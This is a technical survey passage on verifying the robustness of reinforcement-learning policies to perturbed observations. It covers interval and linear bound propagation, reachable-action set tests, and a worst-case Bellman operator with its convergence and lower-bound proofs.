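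$$Q(\text{left}) = (1 + \beta_1) - h_2 = 0.75 + 0.5\beta_1 - 0.25\beta_2.$$

The range is $0.75 \pm 0.75$, or $[0,1.5]$. CROWN with slope 0.5 gives the same range because the parallel lines have that slope.

| Action | Exact | IBP | Lines, slope 0 | Lines, slope 1 | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1.5] |
| stay | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
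| right | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] |

A zonotope is useful because it describes all the outputs jointly, although it is not the tightest choice for a single score. If a robot's two motor commands always rise and fall together, the zonotope can be a thin diagonal strip, while separate intervals would give a full rectangle. Wendl and colleagues use zonotopes for continuous control because they want to control the shape of the action set as well as its size.

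### What the bounds cost

IBP computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit, where an ordinary forward pass computes one value, so it takes about as long as two forward passes. Methods that give tighter bounds take longer, and most of the extra time goes to the hidden units.

To draw the lines for an undecided ReLU, we first need $l$ and $u$. The original CROWN finds them by treating each hidden unit as an output and substituting backwards. In a network with $m$ layers of $n$ units, this takes on the order of $m^2n^3$ operations, compared with $mn^2$ for a forward pass, so it is about $mn$ times slower. In 2018, checking a finished network with over 10,000 neurons took about a minute on one processor core, which was practical for a single check but would be impractical at every step of training.

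*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, a compromise that takes little computation. IBP runs forwards to compute an interval for every hidden unit, then backward substitution runs once, from the outputs only. This takes roughly as much computation as one forward pass per output, or about 18 passes for an Atari policy. Any looseness IBP accumulates in the hidden layers carries over to the output bounds. But IBP is exact for the inputs to the first hidden layer, so using it adds no looseness for a policy with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, which is common for simulated robots, only the second layer's intervals are looser than backward substitution would give.

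Xu and colleagues turned these methods into a software library, auto_LiRPA (short for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis). Before that, researchers had to derive bounds by hand for each new network architecture. The library breaks a PyTorch model into elementary operations and applies a bounding rule to each, much as automatic differentiation applies the chain rule. Users can choose IBP alone, the IBP-plus-backward hybrid, or a forward mode that carries linear functions of the input from layer to layer. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used auto_LiRPA to train the robust PPO agents in their work on perturbed observations.

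| Method | Cost compared with one forward pass |
|---|---|
| IBP | about 2 |
| IBP for hidden units, then backward substitution | grows with the number of outputs |
| Forward linear bounds | grows with the number of inputs |
| Zonotopes | grows with the number of inputs and hidden units |
| CROWN for every unit | grows with depth times width |

Forward mode suits a policy with few inputs and many outputs. Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, has 17 numbers in its observation, which is manageable, but the simulated Humanoid has 376, and a screen image has thousands.

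Measured times are shorter than these counts suggest, because a graphics processor (GPU) does much of the work in parallel. When Xu and colleagues trained a seven-layer network to recognise ten classes of images, each pass over the data took 1.9 times as long with IBP as with ordinary training, and 4.7 times as long with the hybrid. For a larger network, the factors were 2.2 and 9.0. On three small control tasks, Wendl and colleagues propagated a zonotope through the policy at every step, and training took between 1.6 and 1.9 times as long as usual. Propagating the zonotope through the critic as well raised this to between 4 and 5 times.

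### Where the looseness comes from

The simplest cause is a large $\epsilon$. The table shows the enclosure of "left" for three values of $\epsilon$, with the best possible slopes for the linear bounds.

| $\epsilon$ | Exact | IBP | Lines, best slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] | [0.5, 1] |
| 1 | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | [0, 1] |
| 2 | [0, 1] | [−2, 3] | [−0.5, 1.5] |

From $\epsilon = 1$ to $\epsilon = 2$ the exact range stays the same, but the width of the IBP interval grows from 3 to 5. The linear bounds are exact until $h_1$ also becomes undecided, after which no choice of slopes gives the exact range. A larger ball leaves more units undecided and widens the gap between the lines at units that were already undecided. At $t = 0$ that gap is $-ul/(u-l)$, which is $u/2$ when $l = -u$.

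IBP's bounds loosen with depth and width because IBP ignores cancellation between weights. Two linear layers with no ReLU between them are equivalent to a single linear layer with weights $W_2W_1$, so the true radius of the output is $|W_2W_1|\,r$. IBP computes $|W_2|\,|W_1|\,r$ instead. Each entry of $W_2W_1$ is a sum of $n$ products, one per middle unit. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the sum has a typical size of about $\sqrt{n}$, while their absolute values add up to about $n$. With 256 units, IBP's bounds are then too wide by a factor of around 16, and each further layer multiplies the excess by about the same factor. Real networks do not have random signs, and inactive ReLUs limit some of the growth, but the bounds still loosen with depth and width. In their work on CROWN-IBP, Zhang and colleagues also attribute IBP's looseness to ignoring the correlations between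 layers.

CROWN would compute the product $W_2W_1$ in this case and get the exact answer. Its error comes only from undecided ReLUs, so its bounds loosen as their number grows, not with depth itself. The bounds still tend to be loose for deep networks, because loose intervals in one layer leave more ReLUs undecided in the next and give those ReLUs looser linear bounds.

A small network in Xu and colleagues' appendix shows the cancellation problem with two inputs, $x_1$ between $-2$ and 2 and $x_2$ between $-1$ and 3. Its first layer computes $2x_1 + x_2$, which can reach 7, and $-3x_1 + 4x_2$, which can reach 18. One unit in the second layer adds twice the ReLU of the first value to the ReLU of the second, so IBP gives it an upper limit of $2 \cdot 7 + 18 = 32$. The two values can't reach their maxima together, because the first needs $x_1 = 2$ and the second needs $x_1 = -2$. Linear bounds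 lower the limit to about 24, and the true maximum is 20.

Large weights widen the bounds. Doubling a layer's weights doubles the radius of every interval that leaves it. If the biases stay the same, units that a bias had kept on one side of zero may become undecided. The true range also widens, so the excess width of the bounds matters relative to the differences between the policy's scores.

### Networks that were not trained for the bounds

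Ordinary training does nothing to keep units decided or to avoid cancelling weights, because neither affects how well the network performs on clean inputs. The resulting bounds can be useless even when the network is fairly stable. Xu and colleagues tested a recurrent network that judged the sentiment of film reviews with 84.9% accuracy. IBP could prove for only 0.6% of the reviews that swapping one word for a synonym left the correct answer unchanged. Training with IBP raised this figure to about 76%, even with up to six words swapped, and reduced ordinary accuracy only to 79.8%.

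Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with a near-exact solver on image classifiers they had trained with IBP. For handwritten digits at $\epsilon = 0.3$, IBP failed to certify 8.21% of the images and the solver 8.05%. For colour photographs, the figures were 55.88% and 49.98% at $\epsilon = 2/255$, but they differed by only half a percentage point at $8/255$. The looseness of IBP therefore depends on the network, and training can change the network so that a box fits its outputs more closely.

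How training does this is less clear. Networks trained on linear relaxations seem to do it by shrinking their weights. But when Zhang and colleagues tracked the size of one layer's weights during CROWN-IBP training, it kept rising while the bounds stayed tight.

A network trained to suit one bounding method may get loose bounds from another. In the same work, digit classifiers trained with IBP were then checked with CROWN, normally the tighter method. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, IBP left 10.68% of the images uncertified and CROWN left 65.26%. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, the figures were 16.76% and 99.57%. Since slope 0 can't give looser bounds than IBP, the choice of slopes is probably the cause, as with "right" in the toy example. Computing both bounds and keeping the tighter one for each output is always valid and seems sensible.

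Control policies show the same pattern. The Pong agent trained with gradient search is one example. In three other Atari games that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2020, the bounds also failed to certify any action of either the ordinary DQN or the one trained with gradient search. Some of those actions could in fact change, since the agents trained with gradient search lost part of their reward under attack.

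Wendl and colleagues tried four verification tools on two policies for steering around an obstacle, one trained normally and one trained to keep its zonotopes small. The tools had to enclose the vehicle's motion as well as the network's outputs.

| Tool | Standard policy | Policy trained with zonotopes |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | failed | 4 s |
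| NNV | failed | 1,903 s |

CORA, the zonotope toolbox used for the training, was three times slower than CROWN-Reach on the standard policy but ten times faster on the zonotope-trained one. These running times depend on the software as well as on how tight the bounds are. Still, JuliaReach and NNV could verify only the zonotope-trained policy, which suggests that some of the benefit carries over between methods, at least when the training shrinks the true output set and not just one method's enclosure of it.

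### Tighter and faster bounds since 2025

IBP and CROWN remain the basis of most newer methods. *BaB-prob* (2025), which estimates the probability that a network meets a requirement when its input is random, takes its hidden-unit intervals from one or the other. Recent work has mostly focused on getting tighter bounds from the linear functions and running more of the calculation in parallel.

When a verifier splits the problem by branch and bound, each split tightens some intervals. In principle, every later layer's intervals should then be recomputed, but this takes longer than it saves. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) instead uses linear functions that the bounding has already produced. Suppose $w \cdot \tilde{s} + d$ is an upper bound on the margin of some action. The action cannot win wherever this bound is negative, so the verifier can cut that part of the ball away and continue with a smaller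 region.

CROWN draws the lines for each ReLU using only that unit's interval. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) also accounts for how the inputs to a layer vary together. Losing this information hurt IBP on "left". The method still works backwards one layer at a time, but the coefficients it passes to the previous layer are adjustable, so gradient steps can tune them to tighten the final bound. This should help most in wide layers with many undecided units.

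For physical control systems, *Fit-LRP* (2026) uses linear programming to find the best final linear bound exactly. This requires CPUs instead of GPUs, but it beat the best GPU-based branch and bound on some of the hardest problems because its tighter bounds left far fewer subproblems to solve. *GEAR* (2026), a solver for general nonlinear optimisation, uses looser bounds on each box of inputs so that a GPU can process thousands of boxes in one step. Neither approach looks clearly better overall, since tight bounds matter more for hard cases with few inputs and speed matters more for large numbers of easy cases.

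Memory is the other limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads the calculation over several GPUs and obtains identical bounds with 34–39% less peak memory on wide networks. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the network's weights, since each hidden unit may need a different slope for every bound that passes through it. Few control policies are big enough for this to matter, but training or testing a policy requires bounds at thousands of states, which IBP and backward substitution can process as a single batch.

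## How do output bounds become a set of actions?

When actions are discrete, a bound on one action's score can't rule out any action on its own. We have to compare it with the bounds on the other scores, and this comparison can lose as much accuracy as computing the bounds does.

### The interval test

Let $l_i$ and $u_i$ be the lower and upper bounds on the score of action $i$ over the perturbation ball. The interval test keeps action $i$ if

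$$u_i \ge \max_j l_j.$$

The test keeps action $i$ if its upper bound $u_i$ is at least the lower bound $l_j$ of every other action $j$. It never drops a reachable action. If the policy outputs $i$ for some observation in the ball, then $i$ scores at least as high as every other action $j$ at that observation. The score of $i$ is at most $u_i$ and the score of $j$ is at least $l_j$, so $u_i \ge l_j$ for every $j$ and $i$ passes.

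In the three-action example, "stay" always scores 1.25, which is the largest lower bound. "Right" scores higher than "stay" for readings above about 0.83, while "left" never scores more than 1, so the exact set is "stay" and "right". IBP gives "left" an upper bound of 2, so it keeps all three actions. The zonotope (upper bound 1.5) and the lines of slope 0 (upper bound 2) also keep all three. Lines of slope 1 give an upper bound of exactly 1, which rules out "left" and produces the exact set. Their interval for "right" is twice as wide as it should be, but the excess is all at the lower end and doesn't change the set.

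Oikarinen and colleagues use the test in this form, but the appendix of the WocaR-RL paper, by Liang and colleagues, contains a misprint. It gives the condition for $a_i$ to belong to the set as $\overline{a}_i > \underline{a}_i$ for all $j \ne i$, where the second subscript should be $j$. As printed, the condition compares an action's upper bound with its own lower bound, so it would keep every action whose interval has any width. It would drop "stay", whose score is constant, even though the policy takes that action in the true state.

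Their pseudocode for DQN correctly compares each action's upper bound with the other actions' lower bounds, but it uses a strict inequality and also compares each action with itself. As written, it returns an empty set at $\epsilon = 0$, because every interval is a single point. A non-strict inequality avoids this and also keeps actions that can tie for first place.

If the policy network outputs probabilities, it is better to apply the test to the scores that go into the final softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities). Suppose one action scores at most 0, a second at least 0.5, and a third anywhere from $-5$ to 5. The first can never have the highest score. But bounding each probability separately gives the first action a maximum of about 0.38, reached when the third score is $-5$, and the second a minimum of about 0.01, reached when the third score is 5. The test on probabilities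 therefore keeps the first action, while the test on scores rules it out.

### Overlapping intervals

The interval test can keep an action that the policy never takes, even when the bounds on each score are exact. For example, if two actions have scores $Q_1 = s + 1$ and $Q_2 = s$, and the reading $s$ lies between $-1$ and 1, the exact ranges are $[0,2]$ and $[-1,1]$. These ranges overlap, so the test keeps both actions, although the first scores 1 higher than the second at every reading.

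*Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) describes this problem and solves it by cutting the input region into smaller pieces. In the example, the intervals stop overlapping once each piece is less than 1 wide, so three equal pieces are enough. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. If ten coordinates each needed cutting in three, there would be 59,049 pieces.

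To save time, Corsi and colleagues also replace guaranteed bounds with the highest and lowest scores among sampled inputs. In one test, the true range of an output was about 0.0091 wide. Neurify, a formal verification tool, gave an interval of width 11, while 20 samples gave one of width 0.0063. The sampled interval is much closer to the true width, but it is too narrow. An interval test on sampled bounds can therefore drop a reachable action, and it can still keep an unreachable one, so the resulting set is neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation. They accept this because they want to estimate a policy's safety, not prove it.

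### Bounding the difference

A remedy that takes less computation is to bound $Q_i - Q_j$ directly. If the upper bound is negative for at least one other action $j$, action $i$ is unreachable. In the example, $Q_2 - Q_1$ is always $-1$, so the second action is unreachable.

Gowal and colleagues showed how to do this with almost no extra work when the last layer is linear. The difference of two scores is itself a weighted sum of the last hidden units, with weights $w_i - w_j$, so we can subtract the weights first and propagate the intervals afterwards. Let $r_k$ be the radius of the interval for hidden unit $k$. The two methods agree on the centre of the difference, but add different amounts to it:

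$$\text{separate bounds: } \sum_k (|w_{ik}| + |w_{jk}|)\, r_k, \qquad \text{difference: } \sum_k |w_{ik} - w_{jk}|\, r_k.$$

Subtracting the scores before bounding them tightens the bound on their difference by $2\min(|w_{ik}|, |w_{jk}|)\, r_k$ for each hidden unit $k$ whose two weights have the same sign, and makes no difference for units whose weights have opposite signs. With IBP, the difference test is therefore never looser than the interval test, and it helps most when a hidden unit raises or lowers all the scores together.

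Oikarinen and colleagues remove one such shared term by hand. Their DQN has a dueling design, which adds a value for the state to a separate advantage for each action. The state's value shifts every score equally and cannot change which action scores highest, so they bound only the advantages.

Subtracting in the last layer cannot remove errors from earlier layers. In the three-action example, the difference between "left" and "stay" is $h_1 - h_2 - 1.25$, and IBP still allows $h_1 = 2$ together with $h_2 = 0$. The upper bound is therefore 0.75, and "left" remains in the set. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example network with the same problem. The largest difference between its two scores is $-0.3$, but IBP's upper bound is 0.6.

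Exact bounds on the pairwise differences between outputs are enough to decide whether the set contains only $\pi(s)$. Mao and colleagues prove that an output is strictly the largest everywhere in the ball exactly when, for every other output, the maximum of that output minus the first is negative. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues built their robust DQN training around the largest of these differences, penalising the most by which any other action's value could exceed that of the original action.

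### Beating every rival at once

Pairwise tests are not enough to find the whole set. Take three actions with scores

$$Q_1 = s, \qquad Q_2 = -s, \qquad Q_3 = -0.1,$$

and readings from $-1$ to 1 again. Action 3 beats action 1 when $s$ is below $-0.1$, and it beats action 2 when $s$ is above 0.1. It never beats both. But each difference on its own can reach 0.9, so the pairwise test keeps action 3 even with exact bounds.

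We need to ask whether one observation can satisfy all the comparisons together. A cheap way to prove that none can is to compare the action with a weighted average of its rivals. If action 3 won somewhere, its score there would be at least as high as any average of the other two. The equal average of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ is 0 at every reading, which is above $-0.1$, so action 3 is unreachable. In general, we look for weights $\gamma_j \ge 0$ that sum to 1 and satisfy

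$$\max_{\tilde{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)} \Big( Q_i(\tilde{s}) - \sum_{j \ne i} \gamma_j Q_j(\tilde{s}) \Big) < 0.$$

The pairwise test is the special case that puts all the weight on one rival. Any weights that meet the condition give a valid proof, so a verifier can search for them with gradient steps and doesn't need to find the best ones.

Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, use weights of this kind in a method called INVPROP, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. The method encloses the set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs, and "action $i$ scores highest" is one such set. It also uses the assumption about the output to tighten the bounds on hidden units. A simplified version with plain intervals is enough to exclude "left" in the three-action example:

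1. Assume that "left" wins. Then $h_1 - h_2$ is at least 1.25, and since $h_2$ is never negative, $h_1$ is at least 1.25.
2. Because $h_1 = s + 1$, the reading $s$ is at least 0.25, and so is $h_2$.
3. Now $h_1$ must be at least $1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5$, which pushes $s$ and $h_2$ up to 0.5.
4. Two more rounds push $h_2$ up to 1, so $h_1$ would have to be at least 2.25. It cannot exceed 2, so "left" cannot win.

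Repeated tightening also matters in real networks. In one control problem, Kotha and colleagues found that it shrank the intervals in a hidden layer by two orders of magnitude.

A fixed average still fails in some cases. With $Q_1 = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$, $Q_2 = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ and $Q_3 = 0.1$, action 3 is never chosen, because $Q_2$ exceeds $Q_3$ at negative readings and $Q_1$ exceeds it at positive ones. But any fixed average of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ falls to 0 or below, and so below $Q_3$, at at least one end of the interval. Splitting the interval at zero fixes this, because a single action then beats action 3 throughout each half. An exact joint check therefore needs branch and bound or a mixed-integer program.

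### The exact check in practice

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, ran the exact check on a large scale. They divided the system's states into cells. For each cell and each action, they used a solver to search for an input at which the network would choose that action over all the others. This gave them every action the network could choose in each cell, which is the reachable-action set with a cell in place of the perturbation ball. Their work predates the work on perturbed observations.

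The test system was the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. The network had two inputs, five hidden layers of 30 ReLUs and three actions. The table gives the number of actions found, summed over 341,523 cells.

| Method | Actions found | Time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random samples per cell | 344,126 | 173 s | one action missed |
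| ReluVal (intervals and splitting) | 344,127 | 73 s | none |
| Reluplex (constraint solver) | 344,130 | 57,360 s | three spurious actions |

The exact interval-based method was faster than sampling, taking about 70 microseconds per query. It was this fast in large part because the cells were small and there were only two inputs. More than 99% of the cells allowed only one action, which probably made most queries easy. Reluplex's spurious actions came from points just outside the cell boundaries, and a stricter numerical tolerance eliminated them.

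Sometimes we also want to know how much of the ball triggers an action. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) approximates the region where the policy chooses a given action with two unions of polytopes, one inside the region and one containing it. If the inner union is non-empty, the action is reachable, and the fraction of the ball's volume it fills is a lower bound on the share of observations that trigger the action. An action with a tiny share matters little under random sensor noise, but an attacker could still find an observation that triggers it.

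### Continuous actions

With continuous actions there are no scores to compare, because the network outputs the action itself. Liang and colleagues bound each coordinate of the mean action, which is the action the deployed policy takes, and use the resulting box:

$$\hat{A}_{\mathrm{adv}}(s) = \{a : l_i \le a_i \le u_i \text{ for every coordinate } i\}.$$

Andam and colleagues still describe output bounds for policies coordinate by coordinate in 2026. If the action is a single number and the network is continuous, exact bounds give the exact set of actions. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) describes how to get such bounds by using a verification tool to search for the minimum and maximum control output over a region.

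When an action has two or more coordinates, the box can include actions the policy can't be made to take. Suppose a robot has a left and a right wheel, and its policy sets both speeds to the reading $s$, so it outputs $(s, s)$. For readings from $-1$ to $1$, the exact set is the diagonal segment from $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$. An attacker can make the robot drive faster, slower or backwards, but always in a straight line. The box is the full square, which contains $(1,-1)$, the command to spin on the spot. The bounds on each wheel are already exact, so tightening them can't remove this error.

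Several shapes keep the connection between the coordinates:

- **A box with extra directions.** We can bound $a_1 - a_2$ as well as $a_1$ and $a_2$, by subtracting weights in the last layer as before. Here the difference is always 0, which cuts the square down to the diagonal. For six motor commands, the sums and differences of all pairs add 30 directions to the six of the box.
- **Linear bounds before the final step.** If we keep CROWN's linear functions of the observation instead of reducing them to numbers, both coordinates still depend on the same $s$. Searching this set for the worst action means searching over the observation as well.
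- **Zonotopes.** The diagonal is a zonotope with centre $(0,0)$ and the single generator $(1,1)$. Wendl and colleagues store the whole action zonotope during training and pass it to the critic together with the zonotope of observations, so the connection between observation and action also survives.

Boxes and zonotopes are convex, so they fill in the gaps of a reachable set that isn't. The two-motor policy with commands $u$ and $|u|$ has a V-shaped reachable set with no area. The smallest convex set around it is a triangle of area 1, and the smallest box has area 2. The standard zonotope is larger than that box, with area 2.5, and allows first commands as large as 1.5, when the true maximum is 1. IBP's box is larger still, with area 4. The zonotope and IBP's box each contain every reachable action, so their intersection does too, and it is worth using when both are available. Getting closer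 to the V than the triangle requires splitting the perturbation ball, enclosing the actions reachable from each piece, and taking the union of those enclosures.

### Which test to use

For discrete actions, a sensible order is to start with the cheapest test and pass on only the actions it leaves unresolved:

1. Run the policy on the true state and on some perturbed observations, ideally from a gradient search. The actions it outputs need no further test.
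2. Run IBP once and apply the interval test.
3. Bound the difference between each unresolved action and $\pi(s)$, then try other rivals. With 18 actions there are 17 differences from $\pi(s)$ and at most 289 useful ones in total. IBP can reuse the hidden intervals from step 2.
4. Repeat step 3 with linear bounds. It makes little sense to go back to the interval test here, because it needs 36 bounds from the more expensive method, compared with 17 for the differences from $\pi(s)$.
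5. Look for a weighted average of rivals that always beats the action, and tighten the hidden bounds if necessary.
6. Give the remaining actions to an exact solver with a time limit.

During training, there is usually time for only the first few steps. Liang and colleagues use only IBP and the interval test in the DQN version of WocaR-RL. This combination takes the least compute but is also the loosest. For continuous actions, the steps are to compute the box, then add extra directions or use a zonotope, then split.

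The table lists what each outcome proves about one state and one value of $\epsilon$, provided the bounds are guaranteed.

| Outcome | Justified claim |
|---|---|
| The policy outputs the action for an observation in the ball | The action is reachable |
| Any of the tests excludes the action | No observation in the ball triggers it |
| The action passes the interval, difference or averaging test | None; it may or may not be reachable |
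| Only $\pi(s)$ is left | No permitted perturbation changes the action |
| The exact solver runs out of time | None; the action stays in the over-approximation |
| A continuous action lies outside the box or zonotope | The action is unreachable |
| A continuous action lies inside it | None, without an observation that produces the action |

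## How does the set give a policy's worst long-run reward?

An attacker who can perturb every observation can steer the agent over many steps into a state from which it can earn little reward. The lowest ordinary Q-value over $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ doesn't account for this, because the ordinary Q-function gives the expected return if the attack stops after one step. Computing the worst-case value requires finding the attacker's best plan for an attack that continues at every step.

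### The attacker's decision problem

Once the policy $\pi$ is fixed, the attacker faces a Markov decision process of their own, with the same states as the agent's. In state $s$ the attacker picks an observation $\tilde{s}$ from the perturbation ball, the environment responds to the action $\pi(\tilde{s})$, and the attacker earns $-R(s,\pi(\tilde{s}))$. Zhang and colleagues showed that the worst-case value satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum over observations. For a deterministic policy it reads

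$$V(s) = \min_{\tilde{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)} \Big( R(s,\pi(\tilde{s})) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, V(s') \Big),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ when the agent takes action $\pi(\tilde{s})$.

The attacker needs neither randomness nor memory, because a decision process of this kind has a best strategy that depends only on the current state. The same strategy is the most harmful from every starting state. The agent, however, may have no policy that is best in every state when each policy faces its own strongest attacker, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. The equation above therefore evaluates a given policy and doesn't find the best one.

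One way to solve the attacker's problem is to train an attacker by reinforcement learning, but this takes extra interaction with the environment and may not produce the strongest attacker. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) made about seventy training runs to find a strong attacker for an agent. They also proved that the attacker doesn't need a separate value function, because that function equals the negative of the agent's worst-case value. Their proof covers a softened attacker, which is penalized for deviating from a reference distribution of noise.

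As in the one-step case, an observation affects the outcome only through the action the policy takes in response. That action determines the reward and the probability of each next state, so in state $s$ the attacker is in effect choosing among exactly the actions in $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$.

### The worst-attack Bellman operator

A Bellman backup updates a table of values by looking one step ahead. The version that Liang and colleagues defined takes any function $Q$ and returns

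$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)} \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')} Q(s',a') \Big].$$

The action $a$ in the current state $s$ can be any action, even one the attacker can't induce, because the attack begins at the next state $s'$. To find the worst-case value when the attack begins at $s$, we also minimize over the actions the attacker can induce there, which gives $V(s) = \min_{a \in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)} Q(s,a)$.

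When $\epsilon = 0$, the set contains only $\pi(s')$, and the operator reduces to ordinary policy evaluation. If $\epsilon$ is so large that the attacker can induce every action in every state, the operator gives the lowest value any policy could have, regardless of $\pi$.

A small example shows how the backups find a trap. A robot walks along a path beside a drop. On the path it can go straight on or veer to the edge, and either action earns 1. At the edge it can step back onto the path, which also earns 1, or veer again and fall, which earns 0 and ends the episode. Under the policy, the robot goes straight on when on the path and steps back when at the edge. Suppose the attacker can induce both actions in both states, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The table shows two applications of the operator, starting from the ordinary Q-function.

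| State and action | Ordinary Q | After one backup | After two backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| path, straight on | 10 | 10 | 1.9 |
| path, veer | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| edge, step back | 10 | 10 | 1.9 |
| edge, veer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the ordinary Q-function, veering while on the path is harmless because the policy would step straight back. The first backup accounts for the attacker also acting at the edge, which lowers the value of veering from 10 to 1. The second backup lowers the values of the actions that lead to the path. A third backup leaves all values unchanged. The worst-case value on the path is 1, compared with 10 without an attack.

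### Why the backups converge

In a larger problem the values don't settle after two backups, but they always converge. To see why, apply the operator to two functions $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ and compare the results. The rewards cancel, which leaves

$$|(\mathcal{T}Q_1)(s,a) - (\mathcal{T}Q_2)(s,a)| = \gamma\, \Big| \mathbb{E}_{s'} \Big[ \min_{a'} Q_1(s',a') - \min_{a'} Q_2(s',a') \Big] \Big|,$$

with both minima over $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')$. (The first line of the proof in Liang and colleagues' appendix has a plus sign where it should subtract the second minimum, but the later lines are correct.)

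Two minima over the same set can't differ by more than the functions themselves do. Let $a^*$ be the action that minimises $Q_2$, and let $d$ be the largest difference between the two functions. Then $\min Q_1 \le Q_1(a^*) \le Q_2(a^*) + d = \min Q_2 + d$, and the same argument works with the functions swapped. An average over next states can't increase the difference either, so

$$\max_{s,a} |\mathcal{T}Q_1 - \mathcal{T}Q_2| \le \gamma \max_{s,a} |Q_1 - Q_2|.$$

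Each backup therefore shrinks the distance between any two functions to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value. This makes the backup a contraction, so by a standard theorem it has exactly one fixed point, a function that it leaves unchanged. Repeated backups converge to this fixed point from any starting function. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 backups are enough to reduce the initial error by a factor of 100.

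The argument requires both minima to be taken over the same set. This holds because $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')$ depends on the policy and not on the $Q$ that the operator updates. If the policy always took the action with the highest value in that $Q$, every backup would change the set, and the proof would fail.

### Why the fixed point is the worst-case value

Let $Q^*$ be the fixed point. Liang and colleagues argue in one step that $Q^*$ is the worst-case value. The strongest attacker induces the worst available action in each state, so the value under that attacker satisfies the fixed-point equation. A longer version of the argument shows what each property of the set contributes.

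Take any attacker, and let $Q_\nu$ be the agent's values under that attacker. In each next state the attacker induces some action from $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')$, and its value is at least the minimum over the set. Hence $Q_\nu \ge \mathcal{T}Q_\nu$. The operator also preserves order, since larger values at the next state can only give larger values now. Applying it repeatedly to both sides gives

$$Q_\nu \ge \mathcal{T}Q_\nu \ge \mathcal{T}^2 Q_\nu \ge \dots,$$

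and this sequence converges to $Q^*$. So no attacker can push the agent's values below $Q^*$.

Some attacker does reach $Q^*$. In each state, this attacker induces the action in $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ for which $Q^*$ is lowest. That is always possible, because every action in the set has an observation that triggers it. The agent's values under this attacker then satisfy the same equation as $Q^*$, and the equation has only one solution. (With continuous actions, a lowest action exists if the policy and $Q^*$ are both continuous, because the ball includes its boundary.)

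### A superset gives a lower bound

Network bounding gives a set $\hat{A}(s)$ that contains $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ and perhaps other actions. Let $\hat{\mathcal{T}}$ be the operator with $\hat{A}(s)$ in place of $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$. It is a contraction for the same reason as before, so it has its own fixed point $\hat{Q}$. Liang and colleagues state that $\hat{Q}$ is a lower bound on the worst-case value but don't give the proof, which is short.

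A minimum over a larger set can't be higher, so $\hat{\mathcal{T}}Q \le \mathcal{T}Q$ for every $Q$. Applied to $Q^*$, this gives

$$\hat{\mathcal{T}}Q^* \le \mathcal{T}Q^* = Q^*.$$

Because $\hat{\mathcal{T}}$ preserves order, applying it again gives $\hat{\mathcal{T}}^2 Q^* \le \hat{\mathcal{T}}Q^* \le Q^*$, and so on. The sequence converges to $\hat{Q}$, so $\hat{Q} \le Q^*$ for every state and action. The same holds for the values of states:

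$$\min_{a \in \hat{A}(s)} \hat{Q}(s,a) \;\le\; \min_{a \in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)} \hat{Q}(s,a) \;\le\; \min_{a \in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)} Q^*(s,a).$$

With an under-approximation, the inequalities reverse and the result is an upper bound. Running the backups once with each kind of set therefore gives lower and upper bounds on the worst-case value over whole episodes, just as the two sets bounded the harm at a single step.

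The lower bound may be far below the true worst-case value. Suppose no perturbation can make the robot's policy veer at the edge. The attacker can still send the robot to the edge but not over it, so the worst-case value is 10. If loose bounds leave "veer" in the set at the edge, the computed value is 1. This is still a valid lower bound, but including one unreachable action in one state has lowered it from 10 to 1.

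### What the theorem assumes

The policy must be deterministic and have no memory. A random policy responds to an observation with a distribution over actions, so the attacker can't pick a single action from the set. If the policy has memory, a perturbation now can alter what the network stores and so change its actions many steps later, even if the observations are clean by then. The actions an attacker can induce then depend on the earlier perturbations as well as on the current state.

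Liang and colleagues' own PPO agents may break this condition. In their appendix, they describe WocaR-PPO as having a 64-unit long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which carries information from step to step. They report the same layer for the ordinary PPO agents, but elsewhere they describe those agents' networks as fully connected, which would mean they have no memory. Nakanishi and colleagues ran the released WocaR-PPO code in a setting without an LSTM, so a version that satisfies the condition evidently exists.

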